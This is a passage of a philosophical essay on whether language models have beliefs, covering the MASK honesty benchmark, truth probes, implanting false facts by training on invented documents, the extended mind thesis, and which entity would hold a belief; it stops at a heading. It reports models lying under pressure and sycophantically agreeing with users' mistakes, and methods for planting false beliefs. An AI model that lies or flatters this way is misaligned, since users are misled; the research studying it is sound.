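If models have beliefs, they should sometimes be able to say things they do not believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) looks for such cases. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when nothing is pushing it to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

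Each of the 1,500 examples pairs a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a researcher-written prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. To take an example not from the benchmark, a hotel on 42nd Street might ask an assistant to write a leaflet saying the Museum of Modern Art is just around the corner. The researchers also ask the same model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two more indirect questions if the fact is of the yes-or-no kind. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. If the neutral answers agree and the answer under pressure contradicts them, they count a lie.

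They tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. None of the leading models they report on was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. When models neither lied nor were plainly honest, they evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Models trained with more computing power answered the neutral questions more accurately, but they were no more honest and, if anything, lied more.

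These results are a problem for the view that a model believes whatever it is inclined to say. But they do not show that the neutral answer is a belief, because the definition assumes that it is. The examples also assume an intention to mislead instead of testing for one. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction, but a sceptic can still say that an assistant writing a leaflet is like an actor speaking his lines.

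Continuing the conversation could help. Suppose the assistant has written the leaflet, and a guest then asks it to order him a taxi to the museum. If it sends him to 53rd Street, it is natural to say that it believed that address all along and only wrote something else. If it sends him to 42nd, its neutral answer in another conversation no longer seems the obvious guide to what this assistant believes. The benchmark's lie rate only compares answers to separate prompts, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

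### Looking for truth inside the network

Researchers could read the Othello network's board from its internal activity. In the same way, they have looked for a mark that distinguishes sentences a model treats as true from those it treats as false. They feed the model many sentences with known truth values and record its activity at a certain layer, which is one of the stages of its computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the activity at the end of a sentence is a list of 4,096 numbers. They then train a truth probe, a simple classifier that sees only this list, h, and not the sentence itself:

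P(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total to a probability. Researchers call the list of weights, w, a "truth direction" because the probe assigns a higher probability of truth when the model's activity lies further along it.

A probe that sorts sentences correctly might be detecting something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore set four conditions for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

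Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about things the model should know, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why models do well. Testing accuracy on settled facts is not enough, because a state that tracked what is easy to check online, or what most Westerners think, could also pass. Coherence requires the state to respect logic and stay the same when a statement is reworded. If the model counts "Paris is in France" as true, it should count "Paris is not in France" as false. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work on every subject, including cities and numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state in producing its answers. If researchers alter the state so that "umbrellas keep people dry" registers as false, a model that used it might advise someone to go out in the rain without an umbrella.

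Early probes were unreliable. One from 2023 was trained on sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none containing "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated sentences, its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Another method looked for a state that treated a sentence and its negation consistently, without needing labels for which was true, but it was also fragile.

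Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give a clearer idea of why in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes at every layer of four small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar sentences from the fourth layer onwards. But up to about the tenth layer it got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, as one would expect if it tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe did well on both.

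Probes did less well on statements the model had to work out. Poulis and colleagues used sums with up to three operations and statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. For these, the truth direction appeared only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts generalised poorly to them. Telling the model to judge whether a sentence was correct changed the direction and sometimes helped the probes generalise.

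Other recent work also finds that probes work in some conditions but not others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that probes worked almost as well when formal language was changed to everyday language, but did worse with negation and with questions from a new source. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared kinds of truth, including truths of definition, logic, ethics and fiction. Probes trained on one kind usually worked on others, but they failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model goes along with a user's mistake. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked well again.

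Current models do quite well on accuracy for simple facts, and better on coherence than the early results suggested. There is also some evidence of use. Herrmann and Levinstein describe work in which Marks and Tegmark altered a model's activity along a truth direction and checked whether its own verdicts of "true" and "false" changed. Models do worst on uniformity, but that condition matters least to whether they have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because researchers would struggle to use a state that took a different form for each subject. Nobody knows whether the human brain marks every belief in the same way, and people would still have beliefs if it didn't.

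### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can also try to produce a belief in a model and test whether the result behaves like one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in a version of Meta's Llama 3 model. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers stated the claim in the model's instructions, edited its weights directly, or trained it on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted.

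The researchers then gave the model tasks to which the claim was only indirectly relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had the claim in their instructions generally used it, and so did models trained on the documents, unless the claim was wildly implausible. Editing the weights mostly failed. The researchers also challenged the models, either by telling them that someone had just trained them on something false and that they should rely on common sense, or by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. The instructed models often gave the claim up, while the document-trained ones mostly kept it.

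Some results were mixed. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers gave it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as the error. The model seems to be somewhere between believing and not believing, like Inga when she tells her friends that the museum has moved but keeps walking to the old address.

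Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, whether they came from instructions or from documents. Judging by the probes alone, the instructed models would have seemed to believe the claims, but they dropped them when challenged. Slocum and colleagues trained a stricter probe on a smaller model, specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the implanted claims but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. Its successes don't necessarily show that the model disbelieved the claims, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been detecting traces of that.

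Resistance to challenge is a questionable sign of belief, though. Helton holds that a believer must be able to revise beliefs in response to strong evidence, and the model arguing against the cake claim had good arguments. A better test would vary the quality of the arguments, since a believer should resist bad ones and yield to good ones. The tests that only tell the model to "answer according to common sense" are easier to interpret, because they give it no new evidence.

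Implanting false beliefs by training on documents takes a separate run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever claim appears in a marked place in its instructions. They use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it believes", and count a success only if the model acts on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about claims it had not been trained on, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. Training on 100 claims raised this to 65%, and 10,000 claims raised it to 86%. These beliefs still held up less well when challenged than beliefs implanted one at a time.

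Sutradhar and Roger also used a technique that translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it makes more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words were common when the original model processed a false claim, but in the trained model they were about as rare as with true claims. This is better evidence than the model's answers alone. In a further experiment, they rewarded the model for not mentioning its instructions, and its success rate rose on several tests. They warn that this makes the rate harder to trust, because the reward was for almost exactly what the tests measure. The same warning applies to any assistant trained to sound as if it holds consistent views.

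### Can evidence from inside the network show belief?

Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe can tell belief from acceptance. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "acceptance" for treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent and reason from that claim while doubting it. Her acceptance guides what she says, fits with other things she accepts, and covers many subjects, so a similar state in a model could satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

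People tell belief from acceptance by looking at behaviour in different situations. Beliefs change with the evidence but should stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas the barrister's acceptance ends when the trial does. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary a model's instructions, prompts, tools and previous conversation, and to use the results to guide the search for beliefs inside the model. They quote a remark by neuroscientists that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation.

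The results with implanted claims support Friedman and Duede. A model that follows a claim in its instructions but drops it when challenged looks much more like a barrister arguing a case than like a believer. Yet ordinary probes gave nearly the same reading for it as for the model trained on documents, and the difference appeared only when the models were challenged. Friedman and Duede also point out that probe results partly depend on the labels the researcher chooses. In the Othello network, probes for black and white pieces gave very different results from probes for the current player's and the opponent's pieces.

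Cappelen and Dever are more dismissive of these methods, holding that finding an internal state with them is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. To show that it is not necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains all the rules of grammar in one module but who normally talks by adapting sentences she remembers. The module only occasionally checks the results and corrects her shortcuts. They say that she is still following the rules of grammar when she talks, although a scan of her brain at that moment would show only the shortcuts. The checking could even happen outside her head, if other people corrected her. Similarly, a model might be reasoning even if researchers cannot find the steps inside it.

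This is a good reason not to conclude from a failed probe that a model lacks beliefs, but it does not justify ignoring a successful one. Evidence need not be conclusive, as Cappelen and Dever themselves insist in the case of Jones and the knife. If a truth probe works on new subjects and negated statements, and the model's answers change when researchers alter the state the probe reads, that is evidence, though not proof, that the model distinguishes truth from falsehood.

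Their other point, that researchers supply the descriptions of what they find, is stronger. A probe's labels come from the facts, whereas the label "dog's snout" came from someone's impression of a picture. But "true" and "widely believed" pick out nearly the same sentences, so a probe meant to detect one may detect the other. An externalist would add that what a state is about depends partly on its history, which no probe can detect, though researchers often know that history because they or their colleagues trained the model.

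Evidence from inside a model would be most useful where its behaviour is ambiguous. For example, an assistant that agrees with a tourist's mistake about a museum's address may or may not be flattering him. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes trained on other kinds of truth fail on sycophantic lies. To train a probe that works on these lies, researchers need examples of flattery, which they must first identify from what models say and do when nobody has suggested an answer.

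## The extended mind: machines as part of a person's beliefs

Researchers who test a model for beliefs look at what it writes and at the activity inside its network. But if Clark and Chalmers are right that parts of a person's mind can lie outside her body, a museum's address that a model shows on a screen might be part of the belief of the person who relies on it, even if the model believes nothing.

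### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine a shape turning or press a button that turns it on the screen. Imagining a quarter turn takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant would clearly be doing part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, so they see no good reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the player's head.

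Clark later named the rule behind this the parity principle. Something outside a person is part of her thinking if it does a job that we would readily call part of her thinking had it been done in her head.

Otto's case applies the same idea to beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook. He hears about the same exhibition as Inga, looks up the museum's address in it, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers explain his walk and Inga's by a wish to see the exhibition and a belief about the address, so on their view Otto had the belief before he opened the notebook.

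Many people object that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, replies that one could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory, until she recalled it. Nobody describes her like that, because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto uses his notebook in the same way. This reply is convincing while the notebook is in Otto's pocket. But if he has left it in the kitchen, we have to mention a belief about the notebook to explain why he goes there first, and Inga never has to go anywhere to use her memory.

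Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, whose body and brain are exactly like Otto's but whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that the two men have different beliefs. In Putnam's story, by contrast, Oscar and his counterpart behave identically even though their words refer to different liquids. Clark and Chalmers call their view active externalism because the notebook affects what Otto does now.

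Not everything that people consult belongs to their minds. Someone who looks up the museum once in a guidebook probably had no belief about its address beforehand. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case different:

1. He uses the notebook constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it when its information would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
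3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They regard the first three as crucial but are unsure about the fourth, since a person might acquire a belief without consciously endorsing it, for instance through subliminal perception. They also allow that some cases have no definite answer.

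### Confusing a cause with a part

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. They think Clark is committed to answering that it was coupled to the mathematician, and they call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Nerve cells make muscles contract but are not parts of the muscles. Similarly, even if Otto and his notebook work closely together, it does not follow that the notebook is part of his mind.

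In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers replies that he and Clark count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because it does for Otto what memory does for Inga, not merely because Otto interacts with it. That seems to be an accurate account of their argument, but the argument then depends on whether the notebook really does what memory does.

Adams and Aizawa give two reasons for thinking that a person's mind doesn't extend into things like notebooks. First, they hold that thinking involves states with content of their own, whereas ink marks have meaning only by convention. Second, human memory follows its own regularities. For example, people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Adams and Aizawa doubt that anyone will find interesting laws that cover both brains and all the memory aids people use, such as notepads and photo albums.

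Clark answers the point about ink by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words, which they can later read. We would count the pictures as part of their memory, although the words in them have only conventional meanings. He thinks it is enough for a stored sentence to be linked to states with content of their own, as Otto's sentences are when he reads them. Chalmers replies to the point about regularities that insisting on the human pattern is chauvinistic. A creature with a perfect memory would recall the middle of a list as well as the ends, and it would still have beliefs. This reply should appeal to anyone who takes belief in machines seriously.

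Chalmers thinks the strongest objection is that Otto has to look at his notebook and write in it, and perhaps anything a person can reach only by perceiving and acting is outside her mind. Clark describes a woman named Diva who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it through an external silicon circuit. Chalmers reports that Adams, Aizawa and Rupert, the thesis's most persistent opponents, all accept that such a circuit could be part of her thinking, so they do not object to the notebook simply because it is outside the skull. Chalmers replies that a belief stored in a notebook can explain what a person does much as other beliefs can, though he accepts that this means revising the ordinary idea of the mind. People who use chatbots type and read, so the objection applies to them as well as to Otto.

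### A tool that the mind uses

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, prefers to describe the same facts as embedded cognition. On this view, people's thinking depends heavily on things around them, but those things remain tools that the mind uses. Similarly, fully understanding Germany's invasion of Poland requires knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If both descriptions explain equally well how Otto reaches the museum, Rupert thinks we should choose the one that requires less change to our existing ideas.

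He also argues that the fourth condition creates a dilemma. Anyone with a telephone could call directory assistance, get any listed number, and accept whatever the operator said. The first three conditions therefore imply that callers already had true beliefs about every number in the directory, which is absurd. The fourth condition avoids this, because no caller had consciously endorsed all those numbers. But conscious endorsement happens inside the head. If belief requires it, the inside of the head has a special status after all, and it becomes more natural to say that Otto uses his notebook than that the notebook is part of his mind.

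The dilemma does not refute the thesis. As Rupert acknowledges, its defenders need to claim only that part of a belief can be outside the head, and they can allow something inside the head to determine which outside things qualify. Chalmers would add the fourth condition if necessary and accept any remaining surplus beliefs. The fourth condition will matter a great deal for chatbots because a chatbot is more like directory assistance than a notebook.

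### Entries that do not keep up

Weiskopf, in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, accepts that a mind could extend beyond the body but thinks few, if any, do, because notebook entries don't adjust to a person's beliefs as those beliefs adjust to one another. He imagines Waldo, who has occasional memory loss and has written in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street. Waldo then learns that the museum has been demolished, and he remembers this without writing it down. If he also believes, in the ordinary way, that the museum café makes a good latte, he will give up that belief without effort, but the sentence in his notebook will stay as it was.

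Clark and Chalmers could reply that the entry stops being one of Waldo's beliefs at that moment, because he would no longer endorse it if he came across it. But this does not help with Otto, who might write the address on page 10 and the demolition on page 20. He will endorse whichever page he reads, so on their view he believes both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists. Although people do hold inconsistent beliefs, Weiskopf argues that inconsistencies this obvious would be extremely common in extended minds, and that a bigger notebook would contain more of them. These inconsistencies would also make it less useful to attribute beliefs to people. If we tell someone that the museum has been demolished, we expect her to stop believing that it is on 53rd Street, although the entry in her address book will not change.

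Weiskopf describes Wanda, whose electronic memory is plugged into her brain and updates along with her other memories. He thinks its contents would be far better candidates for beliefs than the entries in Waldo's notebook. An assistant that revises its own notes falls somewhere between the two.

### A chatbot in place of the notebook

Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with an assistant on his phone. When he asks for the museum's address, the assistant could take it from a note he dictated or a saved conversation from last month, or generate it from the model's weights.

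Whether Otto meets the first two conditions depends more on him than on where the address comes from. In their 1998 paper, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail on several counts, except for someone who was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Chalmers reports Ned Block's remark that the thesis was false when they wrote the paper in 1995, but that smartphones have since made it true. If Otto always carries his phone and asks the assistant before he goes anywhere, he uses it as constantly as he used the notebook. An occasional flat battery matters no more than being unable to read the notebook in the dark.

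The dictated note also meets the last two conditions, as long as the assistant repeats it faithfully. Otto knew what he was saving, and he saved it because he believed it. But he now depends on the software to find the note and on the model to report it correctly, whereas the wording of a note on paper stays the same.

The saved conversation is a harder case. Suppose Otto asked for the address last month, accepted it and then forgot it. He consciously endorsed it, but the software may have saved it because it saves whatever looks useful, and it might equally have saved an address he doubted. His endorsement would then not be the reason the information is there. Rupert considers a weaker condition, suggested to him by the philosopher William Lycan, under which the person need only have caused the record to exist. He objects that someone can create an enormous database with a single keystroke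 without grasping anything in it. Otto's saved conversation seems to qualify only if his acceptance affected what the software kept, as it would if he had replied "Yes, remember that."

If Otto has never come across the address before, a freshly generated answer fails the fourth condition. There may also have been nothing definite for him to believe before he asked. The notebook contained one sentence about the museum's location, but a model's answer depends on token sampling and on how Otto words his question. He might get 53rd Street if he asks where the museum is, and 42nd Street if he asks an assistant that tends to agree with people whether it is on 42nd. It is hard to say which he believed all along. A model that gave the same address however he asked would remove this difficulty, but he would still be like the caller who had never heard the number the operator was about to give him.

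Weiskopf's objection ranks the three cases differently. The dictated note, like one written in ink, does not adjust to new information. An assistant that manages its own memory could delete its earlier note about the café when it gets information that the museum has closed, which is the kind of adjustment Weiskopf has in mind. But then the software would be changing what Otto supposedly believes without asking him. As an assistant's memory comes to behave more like a system of beliefs, less of what it contains is there because Otto accepted it. The assistant also cannot take account of anything Otto has learned elsewhere and not mentioned.

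### How readily people accept the answers

Clark wrote that mobile access to Google would not count as part of a person's mind because it fails the condition of automatic endorsement. Recent evidence suggests that many people come much closer to meeting this condition with chatbots.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments in which 1,372 people took an adapted version of a test whose questions tempt people to give a wrong answer that feels right. Participants could consult an AI system, which was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people got about 46% of the answers right without AI, 71% when the AI was right, and about 31% when it was wrong. Gizmodo's *Cognitive Surrender Is a New and Useful Term* reports that participants accepted the AI's correct answers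 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* gives a lower rate for wrong answers, 73.2%, across all of the more than 9,500 trials. People who were checking carefully would have rejected far more of the wrong answers.

Surveys of ordinary use give a similar picture. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted language models' output without checking it, and another survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI output. Users have reason to check, since 81% of the people surveyed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said a chatbot had given them inaccurate information in the previous 30 days. However, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which reviews earlier research, notes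 that some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when the model is much more accurate than humans.

People can use an answer without checking it and still not automatically endorse it. A hurried employee might use a figure she half doubts because checking it would take too long. Shaw and Nave's results are better evidence of endorsement, because participants with access to the AI were also more confident, by 11.7% according to Gizmodo, as we would expect if they believed the answers.

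In the experiments, people who trusted AI more, and people who scored lower on fluid intelligence and enjoyment of hard thinking, deferred to it more often. If automatic endorsement helps make a chatbot part of someone's mind, then the less she thinks about its answers, the stronger the case that those answers are part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers can say the same of memory, since Inga does not scrutinise what she remembers. But Otto thought about the address when he wrote it down, unlike someone who accepts a chatbot's answers automatically. The fourth condition captures this difference, which is a good reason to keep it despite Clark and Chalmers's doubts.

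*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for cases in which people rely on an AI system to form and uphold their beliefs. This does not require an extended mind. A tourist who reads an address in a chatbot's reply then believes it in the ordinary way, as he would if a friend had told him. The chatbot causes his belief but is not part of it.

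### What Cappelen and Dever take from the thesis

Cappelen and Dever discuss the extended mind in the last chapter of their 2021 book and endorse it only conditionally. They use it to draw a conclusion about concepts, not to argue that any AI system has beliefs. If AI systems can be competent with concepts, as Cappelen and Dever think the rest of the book has shown, and if some of these systems are parts of people's minds, then those people inherit the competence.

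Suppose a cancer detector sorts patients by a category for which doctors have no word. On this view, a doctor who relied on the detector as Otto relies on his notebook would have the concept of that category herself, although she could not apply it without the machine. She would be doing more than deferring to the machine as an expert, which would not require an extended mind. Putnam deferred to people who knew about trees and still could not recognise elms, whereas the doctor and her detector together can recognise the unnamed category.

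The doctor would still understand little about the concept. She could treat two patients alike because the detector had grouped them, but she could not say what else followed from their belonging to the category. She would have the concept only through the detector's outputs, and it would not connect with the rest of what she knows about medicine. Weiskopf noticed the same gap between notebook entries and beliefs.

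### Outside the skull but inside the mind

Putnam's slogan was that meanings are not in the head. Cappelen and Dever point out that this could mean that meanings are not inside the skull, or that they are not in the speaker's mind. People who assume that the mind is inside the skull will treat these as the same claim. But if a mind can include a notebook, a meaning could be outside the skull and still in the mind. (One sentence in the book states this the wrong way round, but the intended position is clear.)

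"Can Large Language Models Have Beliefs?" distinguishes two kinds of internalism. Skull internalists think that what is inside the skull determines what a person's words and thoughts mean. Extended-mind internalists think that what is inside the mind determines this, even if the mind extends beyond the skull. Twin Earth is a problem for the first view, but not necessarily for the second.

Kripke, Putnam and Burge all reject skull internalism, so one would expect them to reject extended-mind internalism too. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the three may not have to. Cappelen and Dever rely on liberal remarks in the 1998 paper, where Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can be part of someone's mind. The waiter at a favourite restaurant might store a customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, and the wife of the basketball coach John Wooden remembered people's names for him. Clark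 and Chalmers also allow that whether this is so may vary with the context in which someone asks.

Cappelen and Dever therefore conjecture that the experts a person defers to and can easily consult may count as part of her mind when we ask whether she has a concept. They suggest the same about the chains of speakers that Kripke described. A speaker's connection to the chain behind "Feynman" is constant, easy and automatic, and she defers to it by intending to use the name as others have. If the experts and the chains are part of the mind, then so is what fixes meaning.

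This stretches the thesis a long way. Clark and Chalmers distinguished their view from Putnam's because a notebook guides action and the history of a word does not. If someone swaps Otto's notebook for Twin Otto's, he walks to a different street, but Oscar would behave the same way if his word "water" had a different history. Clark and Chalmers also consider whether Burge's arthritis patient might have an extended belief by way of his doctor. They answer that if the patient let his doctor guide what he did about his illness, he would tend to have a true belief that he had some other disease in his thigh, rather than the false belief about arthritis that Burge describes. Burge's result might hold only if the patient consulted doctors purely about the use of words.

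Cappelen and Dever could accept all this, since they offer a conjecture and expect the concept of mind to change as people live with new technology. But if the mind grows to include whatever fixes meaning, we learn nothing new about how names refer by calling Kripke an internalist.

### Incorporating the machine

For most of the book, Cappelen and Dever look for a general theory of content that both people and machines satisfy. In the last chapter they describe a complementary strategy of incorporating the AI into a person's mind. If an AI system is part of someone's mind, what it does is something she does, and there is no separate machine mind whose relation to hers needs explaining. They add that people's ways of perceiving and acting limit which concepts they can have, so extending people with AI may widen what they can think.

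Incorporating a machine into a person's mind changes whose content we are trying to explain, but not how to explain it. If SmartCredit is part of the loan officer's mind, we still have to explain why "high risk" on its screen is about loans and not wheat. Cappelen and Dever accept that the remaining issues are roughly the same as before. The strategy also covers only systems that someone relies on closely, whereas their original method could apply to a program that nobody had consulted for a year.

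### Whether this closes the belief gap

If a person makes the judgement that the TF-Hypothesis requires, a model's output can predicate even though the model believes nothing. This fits the idea that a machine's functions come from the joint purpose of the machine and its users.

Otto's case is less useful here than it looks, because it concerns a standing belief, like the one Inga holds while thinking about something else, whereas a judgement is an event. Once the loan officer has read "high risk" beside Lucie's name and accepted it, she has judged in the ordinary way, and the extended mind thesis adds nothing. To apply before she reads it, the thesis would have to imply that she already believes Lucie is high risk. But she has never endorsed this verdict, so she is like the person who could ring directory assistance but hasn't.

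The Tetris case gives a better argument, because it is about a process, whereas the four conditions are about beliefs. If the officer had sorted Lucie's data in her head before concluding that Lucie was high risk, we would count the sorting as part of the officer's judging. By the parity principle, we should also count it when SmartCredit does the sorting. The program's comparison and the officer's acceptance then make up one act of judging by the officer.

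On Rupert's view, the officer uses SmartCredit as a tool and starts judging when she looks at the screen. His view can also close the gap between predication and judgement, as long as an act of predication in one place can have the function of producing a judgement in another. So only someone who insists that the judgement must belong to whatever does the predicating needs the extended mind. That person can say that the officer, extended by SmartCredit, does both. But then SmartCredit doesn't predicate anything on its own, and Cappelen and Dever originally wanted to show that it could.

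This way of closing the gap has other problems. If the verdict on Lucie is the officer's own judgement, the officer cannot blame the computer when the verdict is wrong, even though she may be unable to give Lucie any reason for it. Clark and Chalmers observe that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On this view, a company that updates an assistant overnight would be altering the minds of the people who depend on it.

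This approach also gives no reason to attribute beliefs to systems that work without people, such as a coding agent that writes notes to itself. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto has a belief in his notebook, but they take for granted that he already has desires and other beliefs in his head. Even if the notes extend the agent as the notebook extends Otto, their argument could not show that the agent has any beliefs to begin with.

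## Which thing would hold the belief

Otto's notebook can be part of his mind only because Otto is already a person who wants to see the exhibition. When an assistant says the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, it is much less clear what corresponds to Otto. It could be the trained weights, one ongoing conversation, the character the assistant presents, or the whole system with its memory and search tools.

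Chalmers asks a similar question about what people talk to when they talk to a language model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) summarise the five requirements he sets for it in *Where is the Mind?*. It has to process the messages and produce the replies itself, persist through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, have the attitudes it appears to have, and be a single unified system. For the museum belief, this mostly means that the believer must last from one use of the address to the next, not hold the belief and its opposite at once, and act on the belief.

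### The weights and the chips

The weights last long enough to hold a belief, since they stay the same across thousands of conversations. They also explain why the assistant gives nearly everyone the same address. But Chalmers points out that a model is an abstract mathematical function, which might never run on any computer. The model also stays fixed during a conversation, while the assistant's apparent beliefs often change.

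If a tourist shows an assistant a notice that the museum has moved, the assistant will send him to 54th Street but still send the next tourist to 53rd. If the weights are the believer, they believe both that the museum is on 54th Street and that it is on 53rd, and neither belief affects the other.

*Claude's Right to Die?* (Goldstein and Lederman 2025) describes two ways to understand an AI assistant that holds many conversations at once. It could be a single agent, like the one in the film *Her*, or its conversations could be like thousands of clones copied from one brain and living separate lives. Goldstein and Lederman think current assistants are more like the clones, because their conversations don't share information, can compete ruthlessly with each other in experiments, and can behave as differently as a thoughtful researcher and a political zealot. They conclude that if anything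 here has beliefs and desires, it is the instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation.

The lack of shared information between conversations is the best of these reasons. One person can play chess against herself or act two very different parts, but if she learns that the museum has moved, she can tell whichever friend asks. The clones would all believe whatever the original brain had learned, but they would not together form an extra believer. Similarly, training can give every conversation the same address for the museum without the weights believing it.

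The chips that run the model process the messages, but a company may compute one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and one chip may handle many users' conversations at once. A chip would therefore hold only part of what the assistant seems to believe in one conversation, mixed with parts of what it seems to believe in others.

### One conversation

An instance can be real even though many machines run it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares an instance to an Amazon shopping cart. Computers around the world maintain the cart, but a customer can put a book in it and find the book there later.

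The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the sense of talking to one companion throughout a conversation is an illusion, because only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connection is much richer, since the network stores numbers as it processes each token and can use them when processing later ones. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens). These links can carry information that is not in the transcript, such as a rhyme that Claude has chosen but not yet written.

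This is a good reply to the claim that only the transcript connects the steps. However, the software often discards the stored numbers between messages and recomputes them from the transcript on another machine. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the same weights will reconstruct almost the same internal states. If the tourist shows the assistant the notice in the morning and asks for directions in the afternoon, it will send him to 54th Street, even if nothing was running in between. Goldstein and Lederman compare such pauses to dreamless sleep.

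Switching models is a harder case. Suppose the company moves the conversation to a newer model halfway through. The old model gave the address as 53rd Street, and the new one gives it as 54th and apologises for the mistake. Chalmers identifies the interlocutor with a thread, a series of steps in which each inherits the conversation so far, so on his view one interlocutor has corrected itself. Beckmann and Butlin think one mind has replaced another, because the new model's internal states replace the old model's. Their view seems to explain the change of address better, since nobody gave the assistant a reason to change its mind.

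Congdon suggests that software could alternate between two models at every token, and he would expect the text to stay coherent. A thread can continue through this, but it would be hard to say what held the belief behind a sentence that two networks took turns writing.

### Splitting one line of reasoning

A conversation can also split in two when a user edits an earlier message, which creates two continuations with the same past. Smolin and Wilder's main experiments inferred a single degree of belief from many answers. They also split the reasoning of two models in a similar way to test how far the continuations agree.

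They gave Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 the same kinds of cases as before, such as a game of Werewolf, and asked them to reason about how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf. For each case they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning, without telling the model to settle on a number, then continued from each one several times, asking for a probability. This gave 750 answers per model in each domain, across 30 cases.

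If a model's degree of belief depended only on its weights and the case, it would not matter which piece of reasoning an answer followed. Smolin and Wilder measured how much it mattered with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers to one case that comes from differences between branches:

ICC = variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

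The result was typically about 0.5, so about half the disagreement came from the reasoning the model happened to produce first. For example, the result would be 0.5 if the average answers of different branches had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the answers within each branch did too, because 10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5.

Smolin and Wilder also had the models answer all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers from one branch still helped predict answers from another, so the shared weights and facts gave the branches something in common. But answers from the same branch were usually better predictors, sometimes much better.

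In uncertain cases like these, it can be misleading to talk about what "the model" believes without saying which instance one means. This is less of a problem for the museum's address, because most branches would probably start from the same stored address and never find a reason to doubt it. The experiment doesn't show that each instance has a private state of belief. All the answers in a branch came after the same written reasoning, and two people who read the same argument might also give similar answers. Giving one model's reasoning to another model would help to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the instance.

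### The character

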